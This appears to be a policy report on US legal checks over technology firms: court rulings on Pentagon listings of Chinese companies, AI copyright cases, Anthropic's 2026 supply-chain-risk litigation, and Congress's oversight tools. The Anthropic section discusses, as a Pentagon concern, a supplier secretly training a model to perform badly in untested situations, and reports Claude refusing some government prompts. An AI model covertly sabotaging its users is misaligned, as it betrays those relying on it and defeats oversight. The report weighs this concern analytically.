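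The case for the exemption is that export decisions depend on intelligence about foreign buyers, and that advance notice of a rule gives those buyers time to stockpile. The case against it is that mistakes can stay hidden. WuXi first saw the report behind its listing when the government produced excerpts in court. A company on the Commerce Department's Entity List, which restricts what Americans may export to it, has no comparable right under the APA. It can ask for removal, but the agencies that put it on the list decide the request.

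The executive branch has tried to exempt more of its actions from the Administrative Procedure Act's notice-and-comment requirement, under which agencies publish proposed rules and take public comments. The Act exempts "foreign affairs" functions, and in March 2025 Secretary of State Marco Rubio declared that these include all federal efforts to control the movement of goods, data and technology across the border. Trade lawyers told Export Compliance Daily (2025) that judges would decide for themselves whether the exemption is that broad.

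Even where the APA applies, judges give the government more leeway on national security. They describe their review in such cases as "extremely deferential". Suits over surveillance have often failed because the facts were secret. Deference is reasonable because a judge can't assess the Chinese military's plans as well as the Pentagon can. But judges can spot some errors without security expertise, such as officials misreading a percentage.

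### Why Xiaomi came off the list and Hesai did not

Companies that challenged the Pentagon list have had quite different results.

| Company | Ruling | What the court did | Position afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xiaomi (smartphones) | March 12, 2021 | Suspended the listing | Removed from the list |
| WuXi AppTec (drug research) | August 7, 2026 | Suspended the listing | Case continues |
| DJI (drones) | August 14, 2026 | Rejected three arguments, accepted one and returned the case to the trial court | Still listed |
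| Hesai (sensors for self-driving cars) | August 18, 2026 | Found a constitutional violation but left the listing in force | Still listed |
| Alibaba (e-commerce and AI) | October 26, 2026 | Suspended a related restriction on lobbyists | Still listed |

In January 2021, in the last week of Trump's first term, the Pentagon put Xiaomi on a list that would bar Americans from buying its shares. In *Xiaomi Corporation v. Department of Defense* (2021), the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia found that the Pentagon's only justification was a two-page memo that misquoted the statute. The memo cited Xiaomi's heavy investment in AI and 5G, which have military uses, and a government award its chief executive had received for building "Socialism with Chinese Characteristics". More than 500 entrepreneurs had won that award, including the makers of infant formula and a chili sauce. The judge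 wrote that phone makers need AI and 5G to stay in business, and that the Pentagon's reasoning could apply to almost any Chinese technology company.

The judge also rejected the Pentagon's reading of the statute, which covered companies "affiliated with" the Chinese military or a government ministry. The Pentagon took "affiliated with" to include a close association or a common purpose. The judge read it to require common ownership or control, and Xiaomi's founders controlled the company. The government dropped the listing two months later.

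Hesai's first listing, in January 2024, may have been just as weak. Government lawyers concluded that they could not win, according to a Financial Times report that the trade newsletter WTTL summarised. On October 15, 2024, the Pentagon cancelled the listing and immediately issued a new one with more evidence and grounds. A trial judge upheld the new listing under the APA.

Hesai then won its appeal on a different argument, that the Pentagon had denied it due process. The Fifth Amendment requires the government to follow fair procedures before it takes away liberty or property. In *Hesai Technology Co., Ltd v. United States Department of Defense* (2026), Judge Garcia wrote that the listing both damaged Hesai's reputation and barred it from federal contracts. The Pentagon therefore had to show Hesai the unclassified evidence and let it reply before deciding. Hesai didn't need to name a contract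 it wanted, because losing the right to compete was enough.

The judges did not rule on the arguments under the Administrative Procedure Act (APA). They left the Pentagon's 2024 listing of Hesai in force, as the same court had done with listings in earlier cases about terrorist organisations, where it cited foreign policy and security concerns. Cancelling the 2024 listing would have achieved little, because the Pentagon had relisted Hesai in June 2026.

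Much of the difference comes from the kind of mistake the Pentagon made in each case. The Xiaomi judge found that the company didn't fit the statute, a problem the Pentagon could not fix with better paperwork. The Pentagon can correct its mistake with Hesai by sending the company the evidence, waiting for its response and deciding again.

The law had also become broader. The statute that replaced the one in Xiaomi's case added companies that contribute to China's defence industry through "military-civil fusion", Beijing's policy of sharing technology between civilian companies and the military. In December 2024 Congress added "affiliated with" to the new statute, which defines it as "in close formal or informal association." That definition is close to the interpretation the Pentagon unsuccessfully argued for in 2021, whether or not Congress was responding to Xiaomi's case. But the broader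 wording can't be the whole explanation, because WuXi won under it. Xiaomi and WuXi both had strong evidence of factual errors, and both asked for an injunction within weeks, while they could still show that customers were leaving.

The choice of argument mattered too. DJI also claimed a denial of due process, but its lawyers argued only that the listing had largely shut it out of its business, which was hard to prove for the world's biggest drone maker. They did not develop the argument about federal contracts that Hesai won with four days later, before a panel that included the same judge.

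### Limits on what a ruling achieves

A ruling may protect only the plaintiff. In *Trump v. CASA*, a June 2025 case about birthright citizenship, the Supreme Court held 6–3 that judges probably have no power to issue injunctions protecting anyone who isn't a party to the lawsuit. The majority thought that a single trial judge should not be able to stop a policy nationwide. The dissenters objected that the government could go on applying an illegal policy to everyone who hadn't sued.

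A judge can still give the plaintiff complete relief, even if others benefit. The Alibaba injunction seems to be an example. A federal law bars the Pentagon from hiring contractors whose lobbyists also work for a company on the government's China blacklist, and Alibaba dropped dozens of lobbyists after it was listed. The judge ordered the government not to deny contracts to companies for using Alibaba's lobbyists (Baptista and Chen, 2026, *Alibaba wins injunction against Pentagon contract restrictions tied to China blacklist*). The order protects contractors who never sued, but it doesn't help the lobbyists of the car maker BYD, which has brought its own case against the same law.

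*CASA* left class actions available and did not decide whether judges can use the APA to cancel a rule for everyone, as they have long done. For AI, the decision therefore matters most for presidential orders and for subjects the APA doesn't cover. For example, an exporter that won a constitutional case against a chip control might get relief only for its own shipments.

Court cases also take time. Xiaomi and WuXi each got an injunction about two months after their listing, but WuXi's customers began asking it questions within ten days. Hesai got an appeal ruling two and a half years after its first listing, and by then the Pentagon had replaced the list in dispute. The judges had to consider whether the case was moot, meaning that no order could help any more. They decided it was not, partly because the old listing might still be hurting Hesai's reputation.

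Judges also depend on other people to carry out their orders. After the Xiaomi ruling, the Treasury confirmed within two days that Americans could keep trading the company's shares, according to the law firm Steptoe. When officials resist, a judge can hold them in contempt, but the marshals who enforce court orders work for the Justice Department. In April 2025 James Boasberg, the judge who later ruled for WuXi, found probable cause that officials had committed criminal contempt by continuing deportation flights against his order. Appeals then delayed his inquiry for months.

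### From piano rolls to AI training

Congress could also overturn a judge's reading of "affiliated" by rewriting the statute, but it could not take away Hesai's constitutional right to see the evidence. Copyright is entirely statutory, so Congress has much more freedom there.

In the early 1900s, companies sold perforated paper rolls that made player pianos perform popular songs, and they paid the composers nothing. A music publisher sued one of the companies. In *White-Smith Music Publishing Co. v. Apollo Co.* (1908), the Supreme Court held that a roll was not a "copy" of the music, because people could not read it as they read a score. The justices recognised that this let manufacturers profit from composers' work without paying them, but said the remedy had to come from Congress.

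About a year later, Congress passed the Copyright Act of 1909, which gave composers the right to control mechanical reproductions of their music. But once a composer had let one manufacturer use a song, any other could use it for two cents a copy. Legislators feared that the leading maker of player pianos, which had signed exclusive deals with many publishers, would otherwise monopolise the business. A court could only have decided whether the publisher or the manufacturer was right, and could not have set a price as Congress did.

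Judges now face a similar question about whether AI developers may copy books and articles to train their models. The developers' main defence is fair use, which permits some copying without the owner's consent. Congress put fair use into the Copyright Act in 1976 as a list of factors, including the purpose of the copying and its effect on the market for the original, but it has not said how those factors apply to AI. Judges can't decline a case because the law is unclear, so they are making national policy on training data through private lawsuits.

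In June 2025 two federal judges in California ruled for AI companies within days, for different reasons. William Alsup held that training Claude on books was fair use and compared it to teaching schoolchildren to write. He also held that Anthropic had no right to build a library from pirated copies, and the company later settled that part of the case for $1.5 billion. Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta because the authors who sued had offered too little evidence of harm to their sales. But he warned that training without permission would often be illegal, since a model can flood the market with competing works.

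The first appeals court ruling on the subject went the other way, as Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win* reports. ROSS Intelligence, a start-up, used summaries of legal rulings from the Westlaw database to build a rival search tool. Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, sued in 2020. The trial judge, Bibas (2025), in *Thomson Reuters Enter. Ctr. GmbH v. Ross Intel. Inc*, reversed much of his 2023 decision and ruled for Thomson Reuters. The Third Circuit agreed on September 29, 2026. Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026), in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, called it "no more than an ordinary copyright case" in which ROSS had copied material to compete with its owner.

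Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) criticises the court's handling of merger, the principle that copyright does not protect words when there are very few ways to express an idea. The concern is that a publisher could control plain statements of law. Madigan's *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* (2026), written for a group that represents copyright owners, treats the ruling as a warning to AI developers. The warning is somewhat persuasive for a model whose output competes with the works it learned from. But the court distinguished ROSS's search tool from generative AI, and its rulings bind only the federal trial courts in Delaware, New Jersey, Pennsylvania and the US Virgin Islands.

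Congress could replace all of these rulings with a single statute that permits training outright, requires consent, or sets a standard fee, as Congress did in 1909. But it overrides courts much less often than it used to. The law professor Richard Hasen counted about 12 overrides of Supreme Court decisions in each two-year Congress from 1975 to 1990, and fewer than three from 2001 to 2012.

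## Free speech and due process in the Anthropic case

The Pentagon labelled Anthropic a risk to national security in a dispute over how the military could use Claude. In 2026 Anthropic challenged the label under the First Amendment, which protects free speech, and the Fifth Amendment, which guarantees due process. It sued in two courts on the same day. A federal judge in San Francisco ruled for Anthropic in August, and an appeals court in Washington ruled for the Pentagon in September.

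### Retaliation, pressure on third parties and notice

The government has wide freedom to choose its suppliers, but it may not punish a company for its speech. To prove retaliation, a plaintiff has to show that it engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would discourage an ordinary person from speaking again, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the response. The government can still win if it proves that it would have done the same thing even without the speech, not just that it could have done so for a lawful reason.

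Courts give the government more leeway when it acts as an employer or a customer. In a 1996 case about a Kansas trash hauler who had criticised county officials, the Supreme Court held that judges should weigh a contractor's interest in speaking against the government's interest in getting its work done.

Officials also can't avoid the First Amendment by getting private companies to punish speakers for them. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the gun-rights group alleged that Maria Vullo, who regulated insurers and banks in New York, had pressed insurers to drop it because of its advocacy. According to the complaint, she told executives at Lloyd's of London that she would overlook other violations if Lloyd's stopped insuring gun groups. The Supreme Court unanimously held that the alleged conduct, if true, would violate the First Amendment. Vullo could criticise the group and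 enforce insurance law against it, but she could not threaten its business partners to silence it.

Due process normally requires notice and a chance to respond before a penalty, as the D.C. Circuit held in Hesai's case. An insult from an official doesn't trigger this right unless the target also loses some legal status or benefit. In 1971 the Supreme Court found such a loss where a police chief had posted notices in liquor stores forbidding sales to a Wisconsin woman. In a real emergency officials can act first and hear objections later. For example, a suspected terrorist group would move its money if it knew the government was about to freeze it.

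### From a contract to a blacklisting

US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it signed a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million with the company. Anthropic's terms for military customers had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which an AI system could select and attack a target without a human decision.

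When the two sides discussed a wider deployment in autumn 2025, the Pentagon asked for the right to use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept these two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous attacks, and that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that lawmakers had not anticipated. The Pentagon said it did not intend to use Claude for either purpose, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*, but it would not let a supplier decide the matter. On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to put "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services.

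Both sides stayed polite in their private emails, but they also argued in public. Amodei published a long essay in January calling for firm limits on AI surveillance and autonomous weapons. Hegseth said the Pentagon would not use models "that won't allow you to fight wars".

At a meeting on February 24, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable. He then gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he said, the Pentagon would exclude it as a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. Together, these threats implied that Claude was both a danger to the military and indispensable to it.

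Amodei refused on February 26 and offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. The Pentagon's top research official responded on social media by calling him "a liar" with "a God-complex", according to the Council on Foreign Relations.

In a social media post on the afternoon of February 27, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. He gave agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out and threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company didn't help. About an hour later, Hegseth ordered his department to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk and said that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Taken literally, this would have stopped an aircraft manufacturer with military contracts from using Claude to answer questions from airline customers.

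Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating the contract, gave the formal reasons later, in a four-page risk memo dated March 2. Hegseth signed the designation on March 3. Anthropic received it on March 4, and that same day Michael sent Amodei new contract language and wrote that "we are very close here."

### Two statutes, two courts

Hegseth relied on two statutes with similar purposes. Anthropic had to challenge his use of each one separately because Congress requires cases under the newer statute to go directly to the D.C. Circuit.

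| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Enacted | 2010 | 2018 |
| Who can use it | The defence secretary | The head of any agency |
| Who might cause the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add unwanted functions or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add unwanted functions, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" it |
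| Notice to the supplier | The statute requires none in advance | Required in advance, unless an urgent security interest justifies delay |
| Ruling | August 27, 2026, for Anthropic | September 25, 2026, for the Pentagon, 2–1 |

Both statutes also require the official to find that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. Just Security found no public record of an earlier designation under the 2010 statute, although the Pentagon doesn't have to disclose designations. The usual worry was that a foreign intelligence service would plant a hidden vulnerability in American equipment.

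### Judge Lin's ruling for Anthropic

Judge Rita Lin, who heard the California case, temporarily blocked the government's measures on March 26 and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on August 27.

She based her finding of retaliation mainly on the officials' words. Hegseth had accused Anthropic of "a master class in arrogance" and "corporate virtue-signaling". In his memo, Michael wrote that the risk had grown partly because Anthropic was using the negotiations for public relations and behaving "in an increasingly hostile manner through the press". The timing also supported the finding, since the penalties came a day after Amodei's public refusal.

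The government answered that it would have reached the same decision if Anthropic had refused in private. Government lawyers noted that the company had campaigned for AI safety for years and that the penalties came only after it rejected the contract term. They also argued that if the Pentagon had wanted to punish speech, it would not have continued to negotiate.

Lin was not persuaded, because the same restrictions had been in place for two years and nobody at the Pentagon had mentioned a supply chain risk until the dispute became public. The continuing negotiations suggested to her that officials wanted to make an example of Anthropic and then quietly sign a deal. She also noted that the government now said it feared Anthropic might secretly alter Claude regardless of what the contract allowed, and she took this as a concession that accepting the Pentagon's terms would not have spared the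 company the penalties. That inference is weaker than the others, because Anthropic's refusal of those terms could have caused the distrust.

Lin did not apply the more lenient test for contractors, because a ban covering every agency and every military supplier goes far beyond ending a contract. She held that Anthropic would win under that test too. She cited *Vullo* to reject the government's claim that the case involved only business dealings, not speech. Hegseth's order to military suppliers resembled the pressure on the insurers in *Vullo*, except that he gave it openly.

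On due process, Lin found that Anthropic had no chance to object before the penalties and learned the factual basis for the designation only after it sued. With advance notice, Anthropic could have corrected a basic mistake in Michael's memo, which warned that the company might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. Anthropic presented undisputed evidence that it can't access a model once the Pentagon has installed it, and the government stopped relying on the memo's warning.

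The designation also failed under the Administrative Procedure Act. Lin read the 2010 statute as covering hidden sabotage by an adversary, not an open disagreement about contract terms. Hegseth asserted that no less intrusive measure would work but did not discuss any. The Pentagon's regulations required a risk assessment from its under secretary for intelligence, but the assessment came from Michael, who had represented the Pentagon in contract talks with Anthropic.

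### Why the claim about presidential power failed

Anthropic lost its argument that Trump had violated the separation of powers. Citing *Youngstown*, the company said that neither the Constitution nor any statute allowed him to order every agency to drop its products.

Lin's reasoning depended largely on how Anthropic presented the claim. Anthropic listed four procurement statutes as examples without claiming that Trump had violated any of them, and it mentioned Congress's control over spending only in passing. Under a 1994 Supreme Court decision, a president who exceeds his authority under a statute doesn't necessarily violate the Constitution. Anthropic therefore had to show that Trump had clearly exceeded any constitutional power of his own, and Lin found that it had not shown this.

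The claim would have been hard to win even with a fuller argument. Truman seized private steel mills, whereas Trump told federal agencies, which presidents ordinarily supervise, what to stop using. Lin still treated the order as part of the retaliation and barred agencies from carrying it out.

### The D.C. Circuit's ruling for the Pentagon

Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the majority opinion in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), and Judge Neomi Rao joined it. They found "ample support" for the Pentagon's conclusion that Claude posed a risk covered by the 2018 statute. Anthropic admits it builds restrictions into Claude, and these had more than once stopped the model from doing what government users asked. A dispute had also arisen over whether Anthropic's contract terms barred the use of Claude in a military operation under way overseas. This left the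 Pentagon unsure whether the model would work as intended.

Lin considered what seem to be some of the same events and thought they showed very little. In one, staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of their prompts, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem. In another, an unnamed Anthropic executive talking to a Pentagon software supplier questioned the use of Claude in an operation. Nobody at Anthropic tried to stop the operation, and Amodei later told the Pentagon that the company had no objection.

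Judge Lin looked for evidence that Anthropic might secretly sabotage its product, while the majority was more concerned with whether the military could depend on it. Differences in the statutes' wording explain some of this contrast. "Any person" includes companies that aren't adversaries, and "manipulate" can cover more than "subvert".

Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's discussions suggested it had other threats in mind. That history is useful evidence of what worried legislators, but they chose broader words in 2018 than in 2010. Even so, both statutes use the words "sabotage" and "maliciously", which suggests that "manipulate" also refers to something more sinister than an advertised restriction.

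The majority rejected the retaliation claim on the ground that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for supporting more regulation of AI. This comparison leaves out the speech that mattered most to Lin, Anthropic's public criticism of the Pentagon's demand. Hegseth plausibly wasn't motivated by Amodei's general views on regulation, but it is harder to believe that he was indifferent to the publicity, given what he and Michael wrote.

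On due process, the majority held that prompt notice after the decision and a fair opportunity to contest it were enough. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports that the government's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, said at the May hearing that the Pentagon needed to act quickly. Anthropic pointed out that the Pentagon also wanted to keep using Claude for up to six months. Acting quickly is compatible with continuing to use Claude if the aim was to stop contractors from building it into more systems while the military replaced it in the old ones. But it is hard to see why the Pentagon couldn't have given Anthropic a few days to respond first, as the same court had required for Hesai in August.

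Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. At the hearing, she had called the Pentagon's action "spectacular overreach" (Whitford, 2026, *US panel weighs if Anthropic risk finding within bounds or ‘spectacular overreach’*). Fifteen outside briefs supported Anthropic, including one from employees of OpenAI and Google, and only one supported the Pentagon.

### The Pentagon's fear of altered models

The Pentagon's best argument is that it can't fully check future versions of Claude. Nobody can read a model's weights as a programmer reads ordinary software. Government lawyers told Lin that models are "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the Pentagon can't evaluate them as it would hardware, according to NPR's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). The Pentagon can test how a new version behaves, but only in the situations its testers think of.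 A supplier could train the model to perform badly in some other situation, and the military might find out during a battle.

Anthropic's methods make this concern more plausible. The company trains Claude to follow a written set of principles that it calls a constitution, so the company's values are supposed to influence what the model does. Swingle also warned of a "very real prospect of new red lines". Michael said that in a December meeting Anthropic had offered exceptions to one of its restrictions if the Pentagon called for permission in real time. A commander might reasonably not want to depend on getting permission that way.

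The Pentagon also has a democratic argument, because voters can remove the officials who decide how to fight but can't remove Amodei. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. He argues that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when an essential supplier "reserves control over lawful military uses of its technology". Thayer works for the America First Policy Institute and wrote the only outside brief on the government's side.

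Anthropic's main answer, which its lawyer Kelly Dunbar gave at the May hearing, is that the Pentagon could have stopped buying Claude. Amodei had repeatedly offered to help with the transition. A company planning sabotage would be unlikely to publicise its objections and then offer to leave. The Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new version of Claude, and the Pentagon decides whether to install it. The installed model doesn't change, and Anthropic can't see the military's prompts. The company also had no technical way to enforce its two contractual restrictions, which are separate from the principles it trains into the model.

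AI models are hard to inspect whoever supplies them, and the government conceded before Lin that Claude was in itself no riskier than any other opaque model. Its case therefore depended on distrust of Anthropic in particular, and much of the evidence for that distrust was the company's public criticism. Distrust is a good reason to choose another supplier but a much weaker reason to suspect sabotage, especially since Hegseth had been considering forcing Anthropic to keep supplying the military.

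The government's reply about contractors deserves more weight. If the Pentagon only stopped buying Claude directly, the model could still reach military systems inside other companies' products. Lin noted that ordinary procurement rules already restrict subcontracts with companies the government has excluded, and that Michael's memo never mentioned the problem. But those rules exempt off-the-shelf commercial products, and the exemption might cover some uses of Claude. The Pentagon could also have written a ban into its own contracts, a narrower step that it apparently didn't consider.

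### What happened between March and September

The penalties affected Anthropic's business before any judge ruled. Treasury, State, Homeland Security and other agencies began ending their use of Claude within days of Trump's post. More than 100 business customers contacted the company with concerns, and one partner replaced Claude with a competitor's model for a Food and Drug Administration contract. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures could cost it billions of dollars in 2026.

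Lin's March injunction suspended Trump's order, Hegseth's ban on dealings with Anthropic and the designation under the 2010 statute. The government complied and did not ask for an emergency stay. But on April 8 the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation under the 2018 statute, so the Pentagon could still exclude Claude from its own supply chain. The judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with wartime military procurement, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

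Meanwhile, other officials wanted Anthropic's newest model, Mythos. The company announced on April 7 that it would make the model available for defensive cybersecurity work, and Amodei discussed it with senior White House officials ten days later. Lin cited news reports that NASA and the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, had begun to deploy it. At the time, the Pentagon was telling two courts that it couldn't trust Anthropic.

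Lin's final ruling cancelled the designation under the 2010 statute and Hegseth's ban, and permanently barred agencies from carrying out Trump's order. It didn't require anyone to use Claude. Just Security notes that the government remained free to drop Anthropic and find a more permissive supplier. An agency could legally leave over price or performance, though after February a judge might want evidence that those were its reasons.

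The D.C. Circuit's ruling lets the Pentagon keep Claude out of its systems and stop contractors from using it on Pentagon work. It doesn't revive Trump's government-wide order or Hegseth's ban on all commercial dealings with Anthropic, so both rulings can stand. But other agency heads could now try to use the 2018 statute the same way.

Contractors may also do more than the law requires. After the September ruling, lawyers at Blank Rome advised them to consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*. A contractor that uses Claude only for civilian work may still find it simpler to switch than to prove that Claude is never used on a Pentagon project. CCIA, a trade association for technology companies, complains of this uncertainty in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities*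 (2026).

### The rehearing petition and the Ninth Circuit

On October 13 Anthropic asked for a rehearing by either the original three judges or all the active judges of the D.C. Circuit (en banc). In its petition, Anthropic argues that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of hostility or bad motive, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Anthropic also objects that Hegseth did not give the advance notice set out in the 2018 statute. Leon Panetta, a former defence secretary and CIA director, supported the request, as did a group of Catholic theologians.

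As of November 20, the court had not decided whether to rehear the case. That day, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it probably would. Morse points to three major cases since 2018 in which the full court reversed rulings that favored the executive branch. The pattern is encouraging for Anthropic, but three cases don't establish how the judges will treat a dispute over military procurement.

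On April 2, the government appealed Lin's March injunction to the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court that covers California. Both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled. The Ninth Circuit doesn't have to follow the D.C. Circuit, and it would be interpreting the narrower 2010 statute, so it could agree with Lin on that statute even if the Pentagon's victory in the D.C. Circuit stands. The First Amendment claims in the two cases overlap much more, and a clear disagreement between the two appeals courts would make Supreme Court review more likely.

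### Which arguments constrained the government

Anthropic's most secure victory was over Hegseth's order that military suppliers stop doing any business with it. The government conceded that no statute supported the order and asked Lin to assume that Hegseth hadn't meant it literally. Anthropic's constitutional claims were less secure because they depended on what officials intended and how urgently they had to act, and the D.C. Circuit accepted the Pentagon's account of both. Courts have helped Anthropic least with the military's power to choose its own suppliers, which both rulings left in place.

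On March 2, Endrias and Rozenshtein (2026) called Hegseth's initial announcement "a show of force that will not stick". They were right about the ban on all commercial dealings. But the Pentagon achieved much of what it wanted inside its own supply chain by using the 2018 statute, with its broader definition and a different court.

Retaliation claims can succeed even when the government cites national security. Just Security compares Lin's ruling to cases in which courts refused to accept security concerns as a pretext for punishing law firms. But these claims need evidence of motive, and Trump and Hegseth supplied an unusual amount of it in public. A more careful defence secretary could leave less evidence by excluding a critic under the 2018 statute, citing only the disputed contract term and not publicly accusing the critic of arrogance.

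## How Congress checks the executive and is checked in turn

The two rulings on Anthropic left the Pentagon free to choose its own AI suppliers, but Congress can limit what the military does with AI. In March 2026 Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, began drafting limits on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, the two uses Anthropic had refused to allow. An Axios story republished by the Office of Sen. Adam Schiff (2026) reported that he might try to attach them to the annual defence bill. In June he introduced the Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act, which would require a clear chain of command for lethal strikes that use AI, according to his office's *Schiff Introduces Comprehensive Legislation to Enact Commonsense Guardrails* (2026). The bill needs support from many others before it can constrain the Pentagon.

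### What each tool costs

A statute is Congress's strongest tool because it binds the current president and later ones until another law changes it, but it also takes the longest to enact.

Members of Congress try to attach proposals that would never get a vote on their own to the annual defence bill, which has passed every year since 1961. A president who dislikes one section has to veto the whole bill to stop it. Trump vetoed the bill in December 2020, partly because it didn't repeal a law that shields internet platforms from lawsuits. The House overrode him 322–87 and the Senate 81–13. That bill contained the statute behind the Pentagon's current list of Chinese military companies and set up a national programme to coordinate AI research. But a few senior members negotiate the final text of the defence bill in private, and they can drop a section that one chamber has already approved.

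An appropriations rider is a condition in a spending law. Since 2011, one has largely kept NASA from working directly with the Chinese government. Riders are hard to veto for the same reason the defence bill is, but they usually last only a year. They are also better for stopping an agency than for making it act. In 2025 Trump withheld about $4 billion in foreign aid that Congress had approved, and the Supreme Court let him keep withholding it while a lawsuit continued.

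Congressional committees can hold hearings without a vote of the full chamber. In the first week of December 2026, members of both parties questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about chips that had allegedly reached China through a company called Megaspeed. Huang said he had not known of any diversion. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, an article in the AI newsletter Transformer, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) expect subpoenas for Nvidia's board, and more once Democrats take over Congress in January, since the majority party normally controls subpoenas. A company that receives a subpoena usually has to comply or go to court. An executive branch official can resist more easily, because the Justice Department decides whether to prosecute people for contempt of Congress. Hearings can embarrass an administration and produce evidence for a bill, but a committee can't use them to revoke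 an export licence.

The Senate also has to confirm the heads of departments and of BIS. Confirmation takes only a simple majority, but a single senator can delay a nomination to get a document or a promise. Presidents can avoid confirmation by running policy from the White House, as Trump did with David Sacks, who became his AI adviser in 2025 without a Senate vote.

### Why Congress can't easily take a power back

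Congress once had an easier way to control the powers it delegated, called the legislative veto. A statute would give the executive branch a power but let one or both chambers, or even a committee, cancel individual uses of it. The Congressional Research Service's *Statutory Mechanisms for Agency Oversight After INS v. Chadha* (2026) traces the device to 1932, when President Hoover offered it to Congress in exchange for the power to reorganise the government. By the early 1980s, hundreds of statutes contained legislative vetoes.

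Jagdish Rai Chadha came to the United States as a student and stayed after his visa expired. An immigration judge suspended his deportation because he had good character and would suffer extreme hardship if deported. The House then passed a resolution overturning the suspension for Chadha and five other people, and the government ordered him to leave. In 1983 the Supreme Court ruled for Chadha. The majority held that the House had changed his legal rights, which Congress can do only by passing a measure through both chambers and presenting it to the president.

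Justice Byron White objected that Congress would now have to choose between writing impossibly detailed laws and giving up control. Later rulings made the loss of control more likely, because courts usually struck out the legislative veto and left the rest of the statute standing. The executive branch therefore kept powers that Congress had granted on the condition that it could veto their use.

The House has 435 voting members and the Senate has 100. If everyone votes, overriding a president's veto takes 290 representatives and 67 senators, so 146 representatives or 34 senators can sustain it.

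| What Congress is trying to do | Votes needed with full attendance | Can the president stop it? |
|---|---|---|
| Cancel an executive action with a one-house veto (before 1983) | 218 in the House or 51 in the Senate, depending on the statute | No |
| Pass a law taking a power back | 218 in the House and 51 in the Senate, and usually 60 senators to end debate | Yes, by veto |
| Pass that law over a veto | 290 in the House and 67 in the Senate | No |
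| Refuse to renew a programme's annual funding | A majority in either chamber | No |

*Chadha* made it harder for Congress to end a national emergency. In 1976 Congress had given itself the power to end one by a vote of both chambers. After the ruling it had to substitute a joint resolution, which the president can veto. In 2019 both chambers voted to end the emergency Trump had declared to pay for a border wall. He vetoed the resolution, and the House voted 248–181 to override him, 38 votes short of the two-thirds required. The same procedure applies to emergencies under IEEPA, the statute Trump used for his tariffs.

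Congress nevertheless enacted nearly 1,000 more legislative vetoes between the ruling and the end of 2013, according to a survey the Congressional Research Service cites. Agencies may obey them because the committees that want to approve a decision also write the agency's next budget. This informal control probably works best on routine spending and is less likely to work on measures like the chip controls of November 2026, which the Treasury and the National Security Council directed.

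Congress can still require an agency to report a decision and wait before carrying it out. It does this for large arms sales, and members can use the waiting period to object. But stopping a sale takes a joint resolution, and Congress has never blocked one that way.

### The supersonic transport and Total Information Awareness

When a programme needs new money every year, a president who supports it has to win a majority in both chambers. The supersonic transport, a planned American rival to Concorde, ended because President Nixon couldn't do that.

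The government had been paying most of the supersonic airliner's development costs since the 1960s, and Boeing was building two prototypes. People first objected to the noise. In 1964 officials flew military jets over Oklahoma City for months to test reactions to sonic booms, and about a quarter of residents surveyed said they could never learn to live with the booms. The physicist William Shurcliff founded the Citizens League Against the Sonic Boom in 1967. By 1970 the Sierra Club, Friends of the Earth and other groups had formed a coalition against the aircraft, and scientists were warning that its exhaust might damage the ozone layer.

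On March 18, 1971, the House voted 215–204 to end the airliner's funding, and six days later the Senate agreed, 51–46. The House narrowly reversed its decision in May, but the Senate didn't. Environmental groups had help from economists and from Senator William Proxmire, who attacked the project as a subsidy for an airliner that might never pay for itself. With margins this small, either the environmental or the economic argument could have been decisive. The House had also begun to record how each member voted on amendments. A year earlier, in a vote without recorded names, members had supported the project 102–86.

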